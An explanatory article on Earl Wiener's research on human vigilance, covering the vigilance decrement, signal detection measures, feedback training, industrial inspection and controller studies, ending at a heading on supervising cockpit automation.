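# Earl Wiener on vigilance and the limits of human monitoring

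## What is a vigilance task, and who was Earl Wiener?

Earl L. Wiener was an American psychologist, engineer and pilot who studied how well people watch for things that seldom happen, first in the laboratory and later in airline cockpits. He earned a bachelor's degree in psychology at Duke University and a doctorate in psychology and industrial engineering at Ohio State University, and he served as a pilot in the US Air Force and the US Army. The note on the editors in *Human Factors in Aviation*, by Wiener, Friedman and colleagues (2014 edition), describes him as a professor of management science and industrial engineering at the University of Miami who, from 1979, took part in research on cockpit automation at NASA's Ames Research Center in California. A footnote to Wiener and Curry's *Flight-Deck Automation* (1980), a NASA memorandum, lists him as a visiting research scientist at Ames.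 He was president of the Human Factors Society (now HFES), the American body for people who study how humans work with machines, in 1988–1989, according to its list of past officers. He died on 14 June 2013, aged 80. In Aviation Week's tribute *Wiener's Laws* (2013), his former student Asaf Degani said that Wiener's research on vigilance and automation had pioneered the study of how people and automatic systems work together.

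### The radar problem and the clock test

Vigilance, or sustained attention, means staying ready over a long period to detect rare and unpredictable signals. Psychologists took it up because of a military failure during the Second World War. British airborne radar observers flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching their scopes for the small blips that indicated German submarines. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a US National Research Council chapter, reports that the observers missed more and more blips as a watch went on, even though they were highly trained and motivated. Undetected submarines went on to attack Allied ships, and the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

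Mackworth replaced the radar scope with a much simpler display, a blank clock face with a single hand that moved round in small, equal steps. Occasionally the hand made a double step, which was the signal the watcher had to report. After 30 minutes, detection accuracy had dropped by about 10 percent, and it kept falling, more slowly, for the rest of the two-hour session.

Mackworth also tested remedies. A telephone call in the middle of the session, a half-hour break, or feedback on performance could each reduce or remove the decline. Urging people to be especially attentive did nothing, as Klein and Feltmate note in *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of the field's first 75 years. This result counts against the explanation most supervisors would think of first, that the watchers were not trying.

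Researchers call this decline the vigilance decrement. As a vigil (one unbroken period of watching) goes on, people detect fewer signals or respond more slowly. In many tasks the decline is complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happens in the first 15. When the task is very demanding, it can start within the first few minutes. Several of Wiener's experiments used vigils of 48 minutes, long enough to capture all of a typical decline.

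Some other animals show the decline too. Klein and Feltmate describe a 2019 comparison in which detection rates fell over three short periods of watching, from roughly 80 to 70 percent in people and from roughly 57 to 40 percent in jumping spiders. Dolphins seem to be an exception. In one study they kept detecting target tones for 120 hours, probably because they can sleep with one half of the brain at a time.

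### What makes a task a vigilance task

In most laboratory versions, the watcher monitors a stream of events, only a few of which are signals. Two easily confused rates describe the stream. The signal rate is the number of signals in a given period, and the event rate is the number of all events in that period, including signals. On Mackworth's clock, each movement of the hand was an event, and only the double steps were signals.

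People detect more signals, and detect them faster, when signals are frequent. They do worse when the harmless events come faster, even if the proportion of events that are signals stays the same. When events arrive at regular intervals, the watcher can rest briefly between them. Scerbo and colleagues removed that chance by making the intervals irregular, and performance got worse.

Signals in these experiments are usually faint, brief, or both. Longer signals are easier to detect, though the benefit levels off at about four seconds. The British psychologist Donald Broadbent reviewed the evidence in 1971 and concluded that detections do not decline when the signal stays in view. A warning lamp that stays lit until somebody notices it therefore differs from a radar blip that fades, and the decline found in the laboratory does not necessarily apply to the lamp.

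Performance that stays level over time is not necessarily good, either. Jerison gave observers three displays to monitor at once and found a decrement from the first signal onward. Adams and colleagues used between 6 and 36 sources, any of which could produce a signal at any moment, and found little or no decline over several hours, though their observers still missed a good many signals. Anyone who relies on a human monitor therefore has to care about both how much the monitor misses overall and whether performance gets worse with time.

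### The measures

Every event in a vigil ends in one of four ways. If it is a signal, the watcher either reports it (a detection, or "hit") or misses it. If it is not a signal, the watcher either correctly stays silent or raises a false alarm. Wiener called false alarms "commissive errors" in his early papers. He and Curry used the phrase again in 1980, when they described the human monitor as prone both to missing critical signals and to making occasional commissive errors.

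The detection rate is the share of signals the watcher reports. The miss rate is the share the watcher doesn't report, so a detection rate of 0.88 means a miss rate of 0.12. The false-alarm rate is the share of non-signal events the watcher wrongly reports as signals.

Some experimenters also record response time, the delay between a signal and the report of it. In a 1958 experiment, Jenkins had people press a button at occasional flashes of light while watching a clock-like device for double steps. As the vigil went on, they detected fewer double steps and responded to the flashes more slowly. A 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced both effects. This suggests that slower responses and missed signals result from the same change, and Buck reached the same conclusion in a later review of response times.

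Early researchers paid most attention to detections and treated false alarms as little more than guesses. This left it unclear whether a tired watcher who reported fewer signals had become worse at seeing them or just more reluctant to report them. At a symposium in 1961, Broadbent explained how to tell the two apart using signal detection theory, a statistical account of how people make decisions on uncertain evidence.

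The idea runs as follows. Each event gives the watcher some amount of evidence that it might be a signal. Signals tend to give more than non-signals do, but both vary from one event to the next, so the two overlap. The watcher reports a signal whenever the evidence passes some cut-off. *Sensitivity*, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average signal and the average non-signal, in standard deviations. The *criterion*, written c, is the position of the cut-off. It is zero at the midpoint between the two averages, and it rises as the watcher demands more evidence. Both come from the two observed rates:

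d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(detection rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so 0.5 becomes 0, about 0.84 becomes 1, and about 0.16 becomes −1.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that early in a vigil a watcher reports 88 percent of the signals and raises false alarms on 5 percent of the other events. Late in the vigil, these figures fall to 69 percent and 1 percent.

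| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| z(detection rate) | 1.175 | 0.496 |
| z(false-alarm rate) | −1.645 | −2.326 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 2.82 | 2.82 |
| Criterion, c | 0.235 | 0.915 |

Misses have gone from 12 in every hundred signals to 31, which looks like a serious loss of ability. But d′ has not moved. The watcher tells signals from non-signals exactly as well as before, and has simply begun to demand more evidence before reporting one. (Many older papers give the criterion as β, which is how many times likelier the evidence at the cut-off is to come from a signal than from a non-signal, setting aside how rare signals are. Here β goes from about 1.9 to about 13.)

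The argument depends on the false alarm rate. If it had stayed at 5 percent while detections fell to 69 percent, d′ would have dropped to 2.14, indicating that the watcher had become worse at the task. Detections alone cannot show whether a watcher has become worse at the task or only more cautious. The difference matters in practice because a clearer display is the natural remedy for poor discrimination, while a watcher who has become too cautious may need a different idea of how often signals come or how serious a miss is.

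People in vigilance experiments make very few false alarms, so a single stray button press changes d′ by a fair amount. Suppose the late false-alarm rate of 1 percent came from two false alarms in 200 non-signal events. One fewer would raise d′ to 3.07, and one more would lower it to 2.67. Many of the disputes about the vigilance decrement depend on numbers this small.

### What researchers agree on, and what they still dispute

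Almost no one doubts that the decrement exists. Researchers also broadly agree that the criterion often becomes stricter as a vigil goes on, that breaks and feedback help, and that no single theory covers all the findings. One explanation for the stricter criterion is that people start out expecting too many signals and then adjust. Craig reanalysed 30 published studies in 1978 and found strong support for this. Watchers at first reported more signals than there were, then brought their reports closer to the actual number. If this explanation is right, part of the decline is a sensible correction by people who have learned how rare the signals are, though missing one can still be serious.

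Researchers have long disputed whether sensitivity declines during a vigil. The dispute began in 1963, when Broadbent and Gregory found that only the criterion changed, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor, using a clock hand that occasionally paused, found that sensitivity (d′) fell. In 1979 Parasuraman tried to reconcile such results by arguing that sensitivity declined only when events came fast and the watcher had to compare each one with a remembered standard, as in listening for a tone slightly louder than the last. See and colleagues challenged this explanation in 1995 with a larger analysis of 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies. They found some loss of sensitivity in the great majority of conditions, across many kinds of task.

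Thomson and colleagues disputed this conclusion in 2016. They argued that many modern vigilance tasks are so short or easy that false alarms are close to zero from the start. If the watcher then becomes more cautious, detections can fall but false alarms can hardly fall further, so the formula shows a loss of sensitivity that never happened. They tested the idea by asking people to pick out words for four-legged animals. For one group, they included the names of creatures without four legs as lures. When they compared responses to the real targets with responses to these lures alone, the apparent loss of sensitivity disappeared and the shift towards caution remained.

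A watcher may also stop watching for a while, by looking away or daydreaming. Suppose the invented watcher from the table, performing as at the start of the vigil, misses everything during one fifth of the time but is otherwise unchanged. Detections drop to about 70 percent and false alarms to 4 percent. The calculated d′ falls from 2.82 to 2.29 and the criterion rises from 0.235 to 0.61, so the watcher seems to have become less able and more cautious, even though the lapses were the only change.

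Recent work has tried to measure such lapses directly. In 2021, McCarley and Yamani varied the strength of the signals and compared performance early and late in the vigil. They found evidence of lower sensitivity, a stricter criterion and more lapses as the vigil went on. The following year, Román-Caballero and colleagues applied the same method to a large existing data set and found more lapses but no loss of sensitivity.

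Klein and Feltmate accept that a measured fall in sensitivity can be an artefact of scarce false alarms or of lapses, but think it unwarranted to dismiss such falls in every vigilance task. They also complain that Thomson and colleagues overlooked large parts of the literature. They want someone to redo the classification of tasks that Parasuraman and See began, using measures that cannot produce a spurious loss of sensitivity.

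## What did Wiener's experiments show about watching for rare signals?

When Wiener took up vigilance in the early 1960s, researchers already knew that feedback helps. Norman Mackworth had found that telling people how they were doing could hold off the decline in performance on his clock test. But feedback is hardest to give on the job, where it would be most useful. Nobody can tell a radar observer which submarines he has just missed, because that information isn't available during a real watch. In training, though, an instructor controls the signals, so he can give as much feedback as he likes. Wiener wanted to know whether the benefit lasts once the feedback stops.

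### Training with feedback

Wiener described his main experiment on this question in *Knowledge Of Results In A Monitoring Task* (1962), a report for the US Air Force. The task resembled Mackworth's clock, and the experiment took two days. On the first day, people received zero, partial or full knowledge of results, the field's term for feedback about detections, misses and false alarms. Their 48-minute vigil contained 16, 32 or 48 signals, from one every three minutes to one a minute, which made nine combinations of feedback and signal rate. On the second day, everyone had 32 signals and no feedback.

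That second day matters because feedback could help in two different ways. People might learn something from it, such as what a signal looks like or how often to expect one. Or it might only keep them interested or remind them that somebody is checking, in which case the benefit should disappear when the feedback does. Researchers can't distinguish these explanations in a one-day experiment. On Wiener's second day, any difference between the groups had to come from something people had carried over from the first. The people who had no feedback and 32 signals on the first day did the same task twice, so their results also show how much a day's practice helps by itself.

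Feedback and high signal rates both led to more detections on the first day, and the groups trained that way still detected more on the second. Momentary motivation can't easily explain this lasting advantage. But the training didn't eliminate the vigilance decrement, since detections still fell during the vigil on both days.

Wiener recommended training operators with full feedback and many signals, even though they would have neither on the job. This goes against the common-sense rule that training should resemble the job as closely as possible.

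It is less clear what the trained groups had learned. Someone who has just spent a day with a signal every minute has good reason to expect many the next day, and may report events that someone expecting fewer would let pass. That would raise detections without improving the ability to tell signals from non-signals. False alarm counts could settle the matter, but they varied so much from person to person that Wiener could draw no firm conclusion. He did see signs that partial feedback encouraged more false alarms than full feedback or none.

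A later experiment suggests how this might happen. In 1985, Dittmar, Warm and Dember compared feedback on different kinds of outcome, as described in Szalma's *Intraclass and Interclass Transfer in Training for Vigilance* (1997). Feedback about false alarms made people more cautious, while feedback about hits or misses made them more willing to report a signal. Partial feedback can therefore raise or lower a watcher's criterion, depending on which outcomes the trainer leaves out.

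Frequent signals may increase both responding and sensitivity. In *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement*, an abstract from the Vision Sciences Society, people responded more often and had higher sensitivity when targets were more common. The decrement persisted there too. But these people were tested while targets were frequent, and Wiener's claim was about the effects that remain after frequent signals end.

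Higher signal rates also seem to help only up to a point. Levine, Romashko and Fleishman (1971), in *Development of a Taxonomy of Human Performance*, pooled 53 vigilance studies, drawing on a list that included three of Wiener's papers. Detection was generally better at one or two signals a minute than at lower rates, but above two a minute it fell well below both levels. The pooled studies used different tasks, and the researchers fitted their curves by eye, so the exact turning point means little. Still, Wiener's highest rate was one a minute, and his results don't support training at rates far beyond that.

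### Does the training carry over to other tasks?

Wiener published a study of the same question in the *Journal of Applied Psychology* in 1963, and in 1968 he published another on feedback over repeated sessions. Szalma lists both among the studies in which the benefit of feedback continued after the feedback stopped.

Wiener argued more boldly in 1967 that such training is mostly general, so people who learn to watch one display will be better at watching others. He trained people to watch a meter, with or without feedback, and then gave them a different task. In one experiment they had to notice brief interruptions in a steady light, and those trained with feedback detected significantly more than those trained without it. In the other they listened for a tone in continuous noise. The feedback group's advantage in this experiment was not statistically significant, but it was when Wiener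 combined the two experiments. The groups did not differ in false alarms in either experiment, which is some evidence that the people trained with feedback had not just become more willing to report a signal.

This is modest support for a broad claim, and later researchers found a distinction between tasks that complicates it. In a simultaneous task, the display shows everything needed for the judgement, as when a watcher checks whether two lines are the same length. In a successive task, the watcher must compare the display with a remembered standard, as when checking whether a single line is longer than usual. In 1994, Becker, Warm and Dember trained people on one kind of task and tested them on the other. Training on the simultaneous task did not improve performance on the successive one. Training on the successive task improved performance on the simultaneous one, but much less than training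 on the simultaneous task itself.

Szalma followed this up with six groups of 16 people, who trained for 24 minutes and then took a 32-minute test. In half the groups, a recorded voice gave feedback during training by announcing "correct", "miss" or "false alarm". The test was a simultaneous task in which they had to spot when two horizontal lines were out of alignment. Feedback raised sensitivity during training on all three of the tasks he used. But only people who had trained on a different simultaneous task, comparing the distances between dots, kept the advantage in the test. Those who had trained on a successive task with similar dots did not.

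Szalma concluded that training carries over only within a type of task, but even people who had trained with feedback on the test task itself, who should have benefited most, kept no advantage in sensitivity. Wiener's view that vigilance training is general looks too simple, but Szalma's experiment doesn't provide a dependable rule to replace it.

### Information or motivation?

Wiener and Attwood returned to training in 1968, combining feedback with cueing. In cueing, the trainer alerts the watcher to a signal in advance, so the watcher sees what a signal looks like without having to find it. Feedback comes after the watcher responds or fails to respond. Diaz and Hancock (2025), in *Knowledge of Results (KR) and Vigilance*, count Wiener and Attwood among the researchers who think feedback works through information or learning. Others have argued that it works mainly by motivating people.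 One piece of evidence is that even fake feedback, unrelated to what the person did, can help stop responses from slowing.

Diaz and Hancock tried to separate the motivating effect of feedback from the effect of the information it provides. They recruited 160 students and analysed the results of 119. Each student watched two-digit numbers appear on a screen, one every two seconds for half an hour, and pressed a key when the two digits were equal or differed by one. There were about two signals a minute. One group got no feedback. Another saw the words "Hit", "Miss" or "False Alarm" together with their response time in milliseconds. A third saw a smiling face after a hit and an angry one after an error, which was intended to motivate them while giving little information. Two control groups saw the same thing whenever they responded, the word "Saved" in one group and a neutral face in the other.

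The group with detailed feedback responded faster than the group with none. No other difference between groups was significant, and feedback had no effect on hits, false alarms, sensitivity or criterion. Hits rose over the half hour while false alarms and response times fell, so there was no vigilance decrement.

The feedback did not help anybody detect more, but this may not count against Wiener's training advice. The researchers acknowledge that the task may have been too easy to leave room for improvement, and performance did not decline, so there was no decline for feedback to reduce. The experiment also had no second day, so it can't show what people retain once feedback stops.

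The results do not fully support their conclusion that feedback works because of the information in it. The students with detailed feedback were not significantly faster than those who saw smiling and angry faces. All five groups gave similar answers to a questionnaire about interest and effort, so the faces probably did not motivate anyone. Diaz and Hancock suggest that exact response times helped by letting people set themselves targets, which is hard to distinguish from motivation.

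### Measuring the decline by changing the signal

An easy or noisy task can hide a decline in detections over time. In the two largest groups of studies that Levine and colleagues pooled, about 85 percent showed a decline, but it was statistically significant in only half. Detections typically fell from about 80 percent to 65 percent in the first hour.

In 1973 Wiener tried turning the measurement round. In an ordinary vigil the signal stays the same and the detection rate falls. In his adaptive task, a computer held the detection rate constant by changing the signal, which depended on the separation of two dots. The method works like this:

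1. The computer presents a signal at the current separation and records whether the watcher reports it.
2. After a detection, it makes the next signal slightly harder by reducing the separation.
3. After a miss, it makes the next signal easier by increasing the separation.
4. Over many signals, the separation settles at whatever this watcher needs in order to detect the chosen share of signals. If the separation then has to grow as the vigil goes on, that growth is the decrement.

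The size of the adjustments determines the detection rate. Suppose, for example, that each detection reduces the separation by one unit and each miss increases it by three. If *p* is the detection rate, the separation holds steady only when *p* × 1 = (1 − *p*) × 3, which gives *p* = 0.75. If a watcher starts to miss more than a quarter of the signals, the separation widens until the detection rate returns to 75 percent.

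This prevents both perfect and very low scores. It also expresses the decrement as a physical quantity, such as how much larger a signal must be after 40 minutes. Designers can use that figure to build a system, but they wouldn't know what to do if they learned only that detections fell by 15 points.

The method can't show why the watcher needs a larger signal, because the computer responds the same way whether the watcher has become more cautious or less sensitive. Rare signals also limit the method, because the computer gets information about the watcher only when one appears. At one signal a minute, it can make fewer than 50 adjustments in a 48-minute vigil, so it will lag behind any quick change in the watcher.

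### Giving the watcher a little more to do

According to the inverted-U hypothesis, people perform poorly when they have too little to do, better as the load increases, and worse again when there is too much. If ordinary vigils give people too little to do, extra work should help, although many people would expect a monitor to do best with nothing else to think about.

In 1964 Wiener, Poock and Steele gave watchers simple mental arithmetic as an added load, and two years later Wiener and Poock studied music and other background sounds. In 1984 Wiener, Curry and Faustina published the experiment that bears most directly on the hypothesis, in *Vigilance and Task Load: In Search of the Inverted U*. Four groups each kept a 48-minute vigil. Two groups had added tasks, and a third had distracting information. The groups with added tasks detected more signals, and false alarms did not differ significantly.

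The false alarm data are only limited evidence that the added tasks did more than make people readier to report signals. Greater readiness should have raised false alarms too, but when false alarms are scarce, a small increase is easy to miss. Suppose a group detects 70 percent of signals with 2 percent false alarms. If its detections rose to 80 percent and its false alarms to just over 4 percent, its sensitivity would not have changed. In 200 non-signal events, false alarms would have risen only from four to about eight.

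The result fits the rising left-hand side of the inverted U, but it does not establish the whole curve. To find the rest, an experimenter would have to keep adding work until detections fell.

### Is watching too easy or too hard?

The obvious reading of the 1984 result is underload, meaning that watchers with so little to do become drowsy or bored, and some extra activity wakes them up. In *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness*, Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003) describe this as the traditional explanation of the decrement. They set out to challenge a related idea, that repetitive watching makes people stop paying attention.

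Sixty-four students acted as quality inspectors for 50 minutes. Twenty parts a minute flashed on a screen for a fifth of a second each, and one in twenty was faulty. Half the students pressed a key for each faulty part. The other half pressed it for each good part and did nothing for the faulty ones. Other researchers had designed this second arrangement to make responding as automatic as possible.

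Detections declined in both groups. Both gave almost identical workload ratings, near the upper end of a standard 100-point scale. If the students had drifted into mindlessness, they should have found the work undemanding, especially in the automatic version. They also reported more distress and less engagement than is normal, and worried more about their performance after the vigil than before. Grier and colleagues concluded that vigilance takes sustained effort and that performance falls as people use up their capacity for it. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews made the same case in a 2008 review, *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful*, adding evidence that blood flow to the brain declines along with detections.

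These findings rule out the simplest version of underload, in which watching is restful and people doze off, but they don't show that exhausted capacity causes the decrement. People rated their workload at the end, and someone who has spent 50 minutes forcing himself to look at dots may well call the task demanding because it was dull. The comparison task, card sorting, lasted only four minutes, so some of the difference in ratings may be due to the difference in length.

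The 1984 experiment is also hard to reconcile with the effort account. If watching uses up a limited supply of attention, a second task should use it up faster and make detection worse, but the groups with added tasks did better.

Both accounts can be partly right, because a long, uneventful watch can give people too little to do (underload) and still require a lot of effort to stay attentive. A small extra task might then help by breaking up the monotony, so that people need less effort to keep watching the display. The low engagement and high distress that Grier and colleagues measured fit this reading quite well.

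On this view, the kind of extra work matters as much as the amount. A task that breaks up the monotony should help, and one that needs the observer's eyes at the same time should hurt. To test this, an experimenter could vary the added work from almost none to clearly too much and record detections, false alarms and rated effort. If boredom is the main problem, moderate extra work should improve detections without making the vigil feel harder. Every addition should reduce detections and increase effort if the main problem is limited capacity.

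## Do the laboratory results hold for inspectors and other people at work?

Factory inspection resembles a vigilance task. Inspectors spend hours looking for defects that are rare, unpredictable and sometimes hard to see. Many researchers therefore assumed that laboratory findings would apply to inspectors with enough practice, according to Embrey's 1976 doctoral thesis reviewing the early work, *Signal Detection Theory in the Analysis and Optimisation of Industrial Inspection Tasks*. Others doubted it, and Wiener joined the argument.

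### How inspection differs from watching a clock

A watcher at Mackworth's clock knew where to look, but inspectors usually have to search, moving their eyes over an item and seeing only a small area well at each stop. If a fault never falls within one of those areas, they will miss it however alert they are. Once they notice something, they have to decide whether it is bad enough to reject, and a scratch may be on the border of what the customer will accept. Suppose inspectors find 90 percent of the faults and reject 90 percent of the ones they find. They catch only 81 percent overall, and a count of missed faults can't show how many they failed to notice and how many they noticed but accepted.

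Time affects both steps. Embrey describes Colin Drury's comparison of studies on coins, bottles, food and sheet glass. In all of them, people who had longer to look at each item rejected more faulty items but also more good ones. Drury attributed this to longer searches turning up more suspicious marks, some of them harmless. Many inspectors can also set their own pace and linger over a doubtful item, whereas a laboratory watcher has to catch the signal when it comes.

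Colleagues and unclear standards can also affect inspectors' decisions. In one hosiery factory, menders earned much more when inspectors classed faulty goods as mendable. The inspectors, who had no clear standards to point to, classed virtually everything as mendable. Elsewhere, some fabric inspectors rejected 53 percent of the product while others in the same group rejected 13 percent, because nobody had told some of them that the specification allowed a tolerance of 3 millimetres. Improving the inspectors' sustained attention would not have fixed either problem.

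An invented example shows why production managers may complain about inspectors who are doing fairly well. Of 10,000 parts, 1 percent are defective. The inspector misses 20 percent of the defective parts and rejects 2 percent of the good ones.

| | Rejected | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective parts | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Good parts | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| All parts | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

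The inspector has cut the share of defective parts from 1 percent to about 0.2 percent. But only 80 of the 278 rejected parts are defective, so about seven in ten rejected parts are fine. This happens because good parts outnumber defective ones by 99 to 1, and the share of rejected parts that are fine rises as the factory makes fewer defective ones. If only one part in 1,000 were defective, the same inspector would reject about 208 parts, and 8 of them would be defective. Inspectors who hear complaints about scrap have a reason to demand more evidence before rejecting a part. If they do, more defects get through.

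The table doesn't show whether there was a vigilance decrement, because the totals would be the same if the inspector missed those 20 defects at a steady rate all day or mostly in the last hour.

### Wiener on inspectors

Embrey draws on Wiener's 1975 chapter on individual and group differences in inspection mainly for its remarks about motivation. Wiener was surprised that scientists had studied inspectors' motivation so little, given how popular motivational schemes were in industry. Specialists in inspection tended to reject financial incentives, but he pointed out that their reasons might not apply to other incentives, such as knowledge of results. Money had also done little to maintain performance in vigilance experiments, but Embrey, citing a 1969 paper by Wiener, suggests that the sums may have been unrealistically small.

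Inspectors differ widely in how well they perform, and researchers have had little success in predicting who will do well. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century* (See, Drury and colleagues, 2017) includes Ann Speed's account of seven studies with more than 1,000 airport security officers. Her team tried tests of eyesight, spatial reasoning and general intelligence, among others. No test or group of tests explained more than 4 percent of the variation in how accurately the officers searched bags. Such tests would therefore give employers little help in choosing good inspectors.

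Wiener returned to the subject in 1984 with a chapter called "Vigilance and Inspection". By then, researchers had been arguing for 15 years about whether the results of vigilance research applied to inspection.

### The 1969 objection and Wiener's answer

In 1969 Smith and Lucaccini argued in the journal *Human Factors* that there was little or no evidence that the decrement seen in the laboratory also occurs in industrial or military work. According to Embrey, their explanation was that industrial tasks are more complex than laboratory ones, and that people in experiments have little motivation to keep concentrating on something meaningless. If they were right, the decrement is largely a product of the experiments.

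Belt tested this in 1971 by giving the same people a laboratory vigilance task and a realistic simulation of industrial inspection. Their performance declined on the laboratory task but held steady on the inspection task, and their comments suggested that they had been more motivated to do the inspection. This supports Smith and Lucaccini, although nobody was doing either task as a job. But *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) lists another simulation, Badalamente and Ayoub's experiment on assembly-line inspection, among those that found a decrement. *Human Factors* published that experiment and Smith and Lucaccini's objection in the same year.

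Wiener answered in the same journal in 1987, in "Application of Vigilance Research: Rare, Medium, or Well Done?". He agreed that the research had had little effect on real systems. He blamed this partly on a lack of field data and partly on how few people had tried to connect the laboratory with the workplace. This is a weaker criticism than the one from 1969. If hardly anyone has measured the decrement at work, the lack of evidence for it there is only a weak reason to think it doesn't occur.

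Jack Adams discussed the criticisms in a companion paper in the same issue. The critics could fairly have cited his own experiments, which used many sources of signals and showed little or no decline. Those experiments were closer to a real operator's job than watching a single clock hand was.

Field data are scarce because usually nobody records the defects that inspectors miss, and researchers who don't know how many defects there were can't calculate a detection rate. Signals are also rare in real work, so a study has to be very large to contain enough of them. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found 608 studies of the vigilance decrement in Medline, an index of medical research, but only four studies that had looked for it in real work. In March 2026, *Human Factors* published *Vigilance Research Beyond the Laboratory*, which offers practical guidance on running vigilance studies in less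 traditional settings. The paper doesn't settle whether performance at work declines, but it addresses the gap Wiener had described in the same journal 39 years earlier.

### How much do working inspectors miss?

There is better evidence about how many defects inspectors miss overall. Drury and Addison's *An Industrial Study of the Effects of Feedback and Fault Density* (1973) used ten months of records from a group of inspectors who checked glass items on a production line. After twelve weeks, the inspectors began getting faster feedback on their performance. The percentage of faults they missed fell by half, and a signal detection analysis showed that they had become better at telling faulty items from good ones.

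This is strong practical support for the kind of feedback Wiener had tested in the laboratory. The comparison was between slower and faster feedback, so it does not test his claim that the benefit lasts after feedback stops. It was also made before and after the change in a single group, so other changes at the factory may have contributed. Embrey adds that the results can't show whether the feedback worked by informing the inspectors or by motivating them.

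The glass inspectors caught a smaller share of the faults when the incoming glass was better. Laboratory watchers also detect fewer signals when signals are rare, but Drury and Addison found a specific reason in the factory, where the inspectors seemed to be trying to keep the percentage of defective items leaving the line constant. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that they aim to let through about 20 defects in every 10,000 items. They have to catch 80 when 100 arrive but only 20 when 40 arrive, so their detection rate drops from 80 to 50 percent without any loss of attention.

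Judi See tested inspectors under more controlled conditions for Sandia National Laboratories, which works on US nuclear weapons. The inspectors had all done visual inspection routinely for at least a year. They trained until they reached 90 percent accuracy, then examined small foil tabs for creases, tears and other defects, taking about a minute over each one (See, 2014, *Visual Inspection Reliability Study*).

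The results appeared the following year in See's *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts* (2015). The 82 inspectors rejected 85 percent of the defective items, slightly better than an industry average of 80 percent, but they also rejected 35 percent of the good ones. By the formulas used earlier for laboratory watchers, this is a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.4, compared with 2.9 for the invented inspector in the table. Their criterion was below zero, so they leaned towards rejecting, which may be sensible when a missed defect could end up in a nuclear weapon. They found it hard to tell good parts from bad even though they had plenty of experience and were in no great hurry.

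See and colleagues put the typical error rate in inspection at 20 to 30 percent. Like the Sandia results, this is an overall level rather than a decline over time, so it gives no reason to expect that more rest breaks would help.

### Does performance decline during a spell of work?

One way to answer the 1969 objection is to see whether skilled professionals show the decline. Thackray and Touchstone (1982), in *Performance of Air Traffic Control Specialists on a Laboratory Radar Monitoring Task*, tested this for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. Sixteen experienced air traffic controllers watched a simulated radar screen for two hours. The screen always showed 16 aircraft, and ten times in each half hour one aircraft's altitude went outside set limits. The controllers had to press a button as soon as they noticed. Half of them then corrected the altitude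 themselves, while the other half stepped in only if a computer failed to correct it. The two groups did not differ significantly.

Thackray and Touchstone compared the controllers with 16 college students from an earlier study. The controllers responded faster, and 14 of them missed nothing, compared with 8 of the students. But both groups slowed by a similar amount in the last half hour.

So the controllers' skill improved their overall performance without preventing the decline. They responded more slowly over time, but missed only 2 of their 640 signals. Each wrong altitude could stay on the screen for a minute, so even a slow response usually counted as a detection. Thackray and Touchstone concede that the slowing itself was not very impressive, but they worried that a less alert controller would also react badly to an emergency, which they had not tested. The controllers were also doing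 a laboratory task, which they rated very monotonous. The study shows that the decrement also affects experienced controllers, but not that it occurs in real air traffic control.

Much of the research on particular occupations has the same limitation. *The dangers of occupational vigilance*, a review of twelve studies in areas such as the military, health care and nuclear operations, reports consistent declines in vigilance within 5 to 15 minutes. That evidence relies heavily on laboratory simulations.

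Studies of people doing their actual jobs have produced different results from those in the laboratory. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues analysed breast-screening mammograms from more than a million women in England, which 360 experts had examined as part of their normal work. The experts read up to 200 women's mammograms without a break of 20 minutes or more, which took most of them over two hours. Their cancer detection rate did not change during these sessions, and they became faster. They recalled 4.66 percent of women for further tests at the start of a session and 3.24 percent by the 200th woman, mainly because they raised fewer false alarms.

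A similar study of 610,104 women in Norway did find a small drop in cancer detections and a larger drop in false alarms. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that experts in both countries began to demand more evidence as the session went on. This may have left detections unchanged in England because the experts there started out recalling women on very slight signs of cancer.

They conclude that the prediction from the laboratory literature is wrong for reading mammograms. That is true if the prediction is that detection always declines over a long watch. But a mammogram stays on the screen until the expert finishes with it, and Broadbent had concluded in 1971 that detections don't decline when the signal stays in view. The experts could also choose when to rest. A careful reader of the laboratory work would not have expected them to perform like radar observers looking for brief blips.

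Airport baggage screeners have less control over their pace, because passengers keep arriving. Airports also insert images of fictional weapons into the X-rays of real bags, so researchers know when a signal has appeared, which they don't in most workplaces. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) describes a four-month study at an international airport, where 22 screeners worked for up to 60 minutes at a time and 19 others kept to the usual 20. Both groups detected about 86 percent of the fictional threats.

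In the longer sessions, detection held steady when screeners handled bags at a low or average rate. When the rate was high, detection fell over time, and the screeners also sped up and sent fewer bags for a manual search. So a decrement can occur in real work, at least under heavy load. The decrement may be larger than was measured, because screeners could stop when they felt tired. Their sessions lasted about 35 minutes on average, and those who stayed for the full hour may have been the ones coping best.

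A European regulation sets the 20-minute limit. Citing an airport security expert, Buser and colleagues say the limit probably came from vigilance research rather than research on X-ray screening. If so, vigilance research has affected a real system after all, but without the work Wiener had found missing, which would have connected the laboratory to the workplace. Buser and colleagues suggest that airports consider allowing 30 or 40 minutes instead.

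## Why did Wiener doubt that people could safely supervise automation, and was he right?

When an autopilot is flying, the pilots have to watch it, notice if it fails and take over. This is called supervisory monitoring, and Wiener is best known for doubting that people can do it reliably. His doubts went back to his earliest vigilance research. In 1980 Wiener and Curry described a Pan American Boeing 707 that lost 30,000 feet over the Atlantic after its autopilot disengaged without anyone noticing. They cited Wiener's 1962 report on training watchers with feedback as their source, so he was evidently already thinking about autopilots when the people in his experiments were watching a clock hand.

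### Two unnoticed descents

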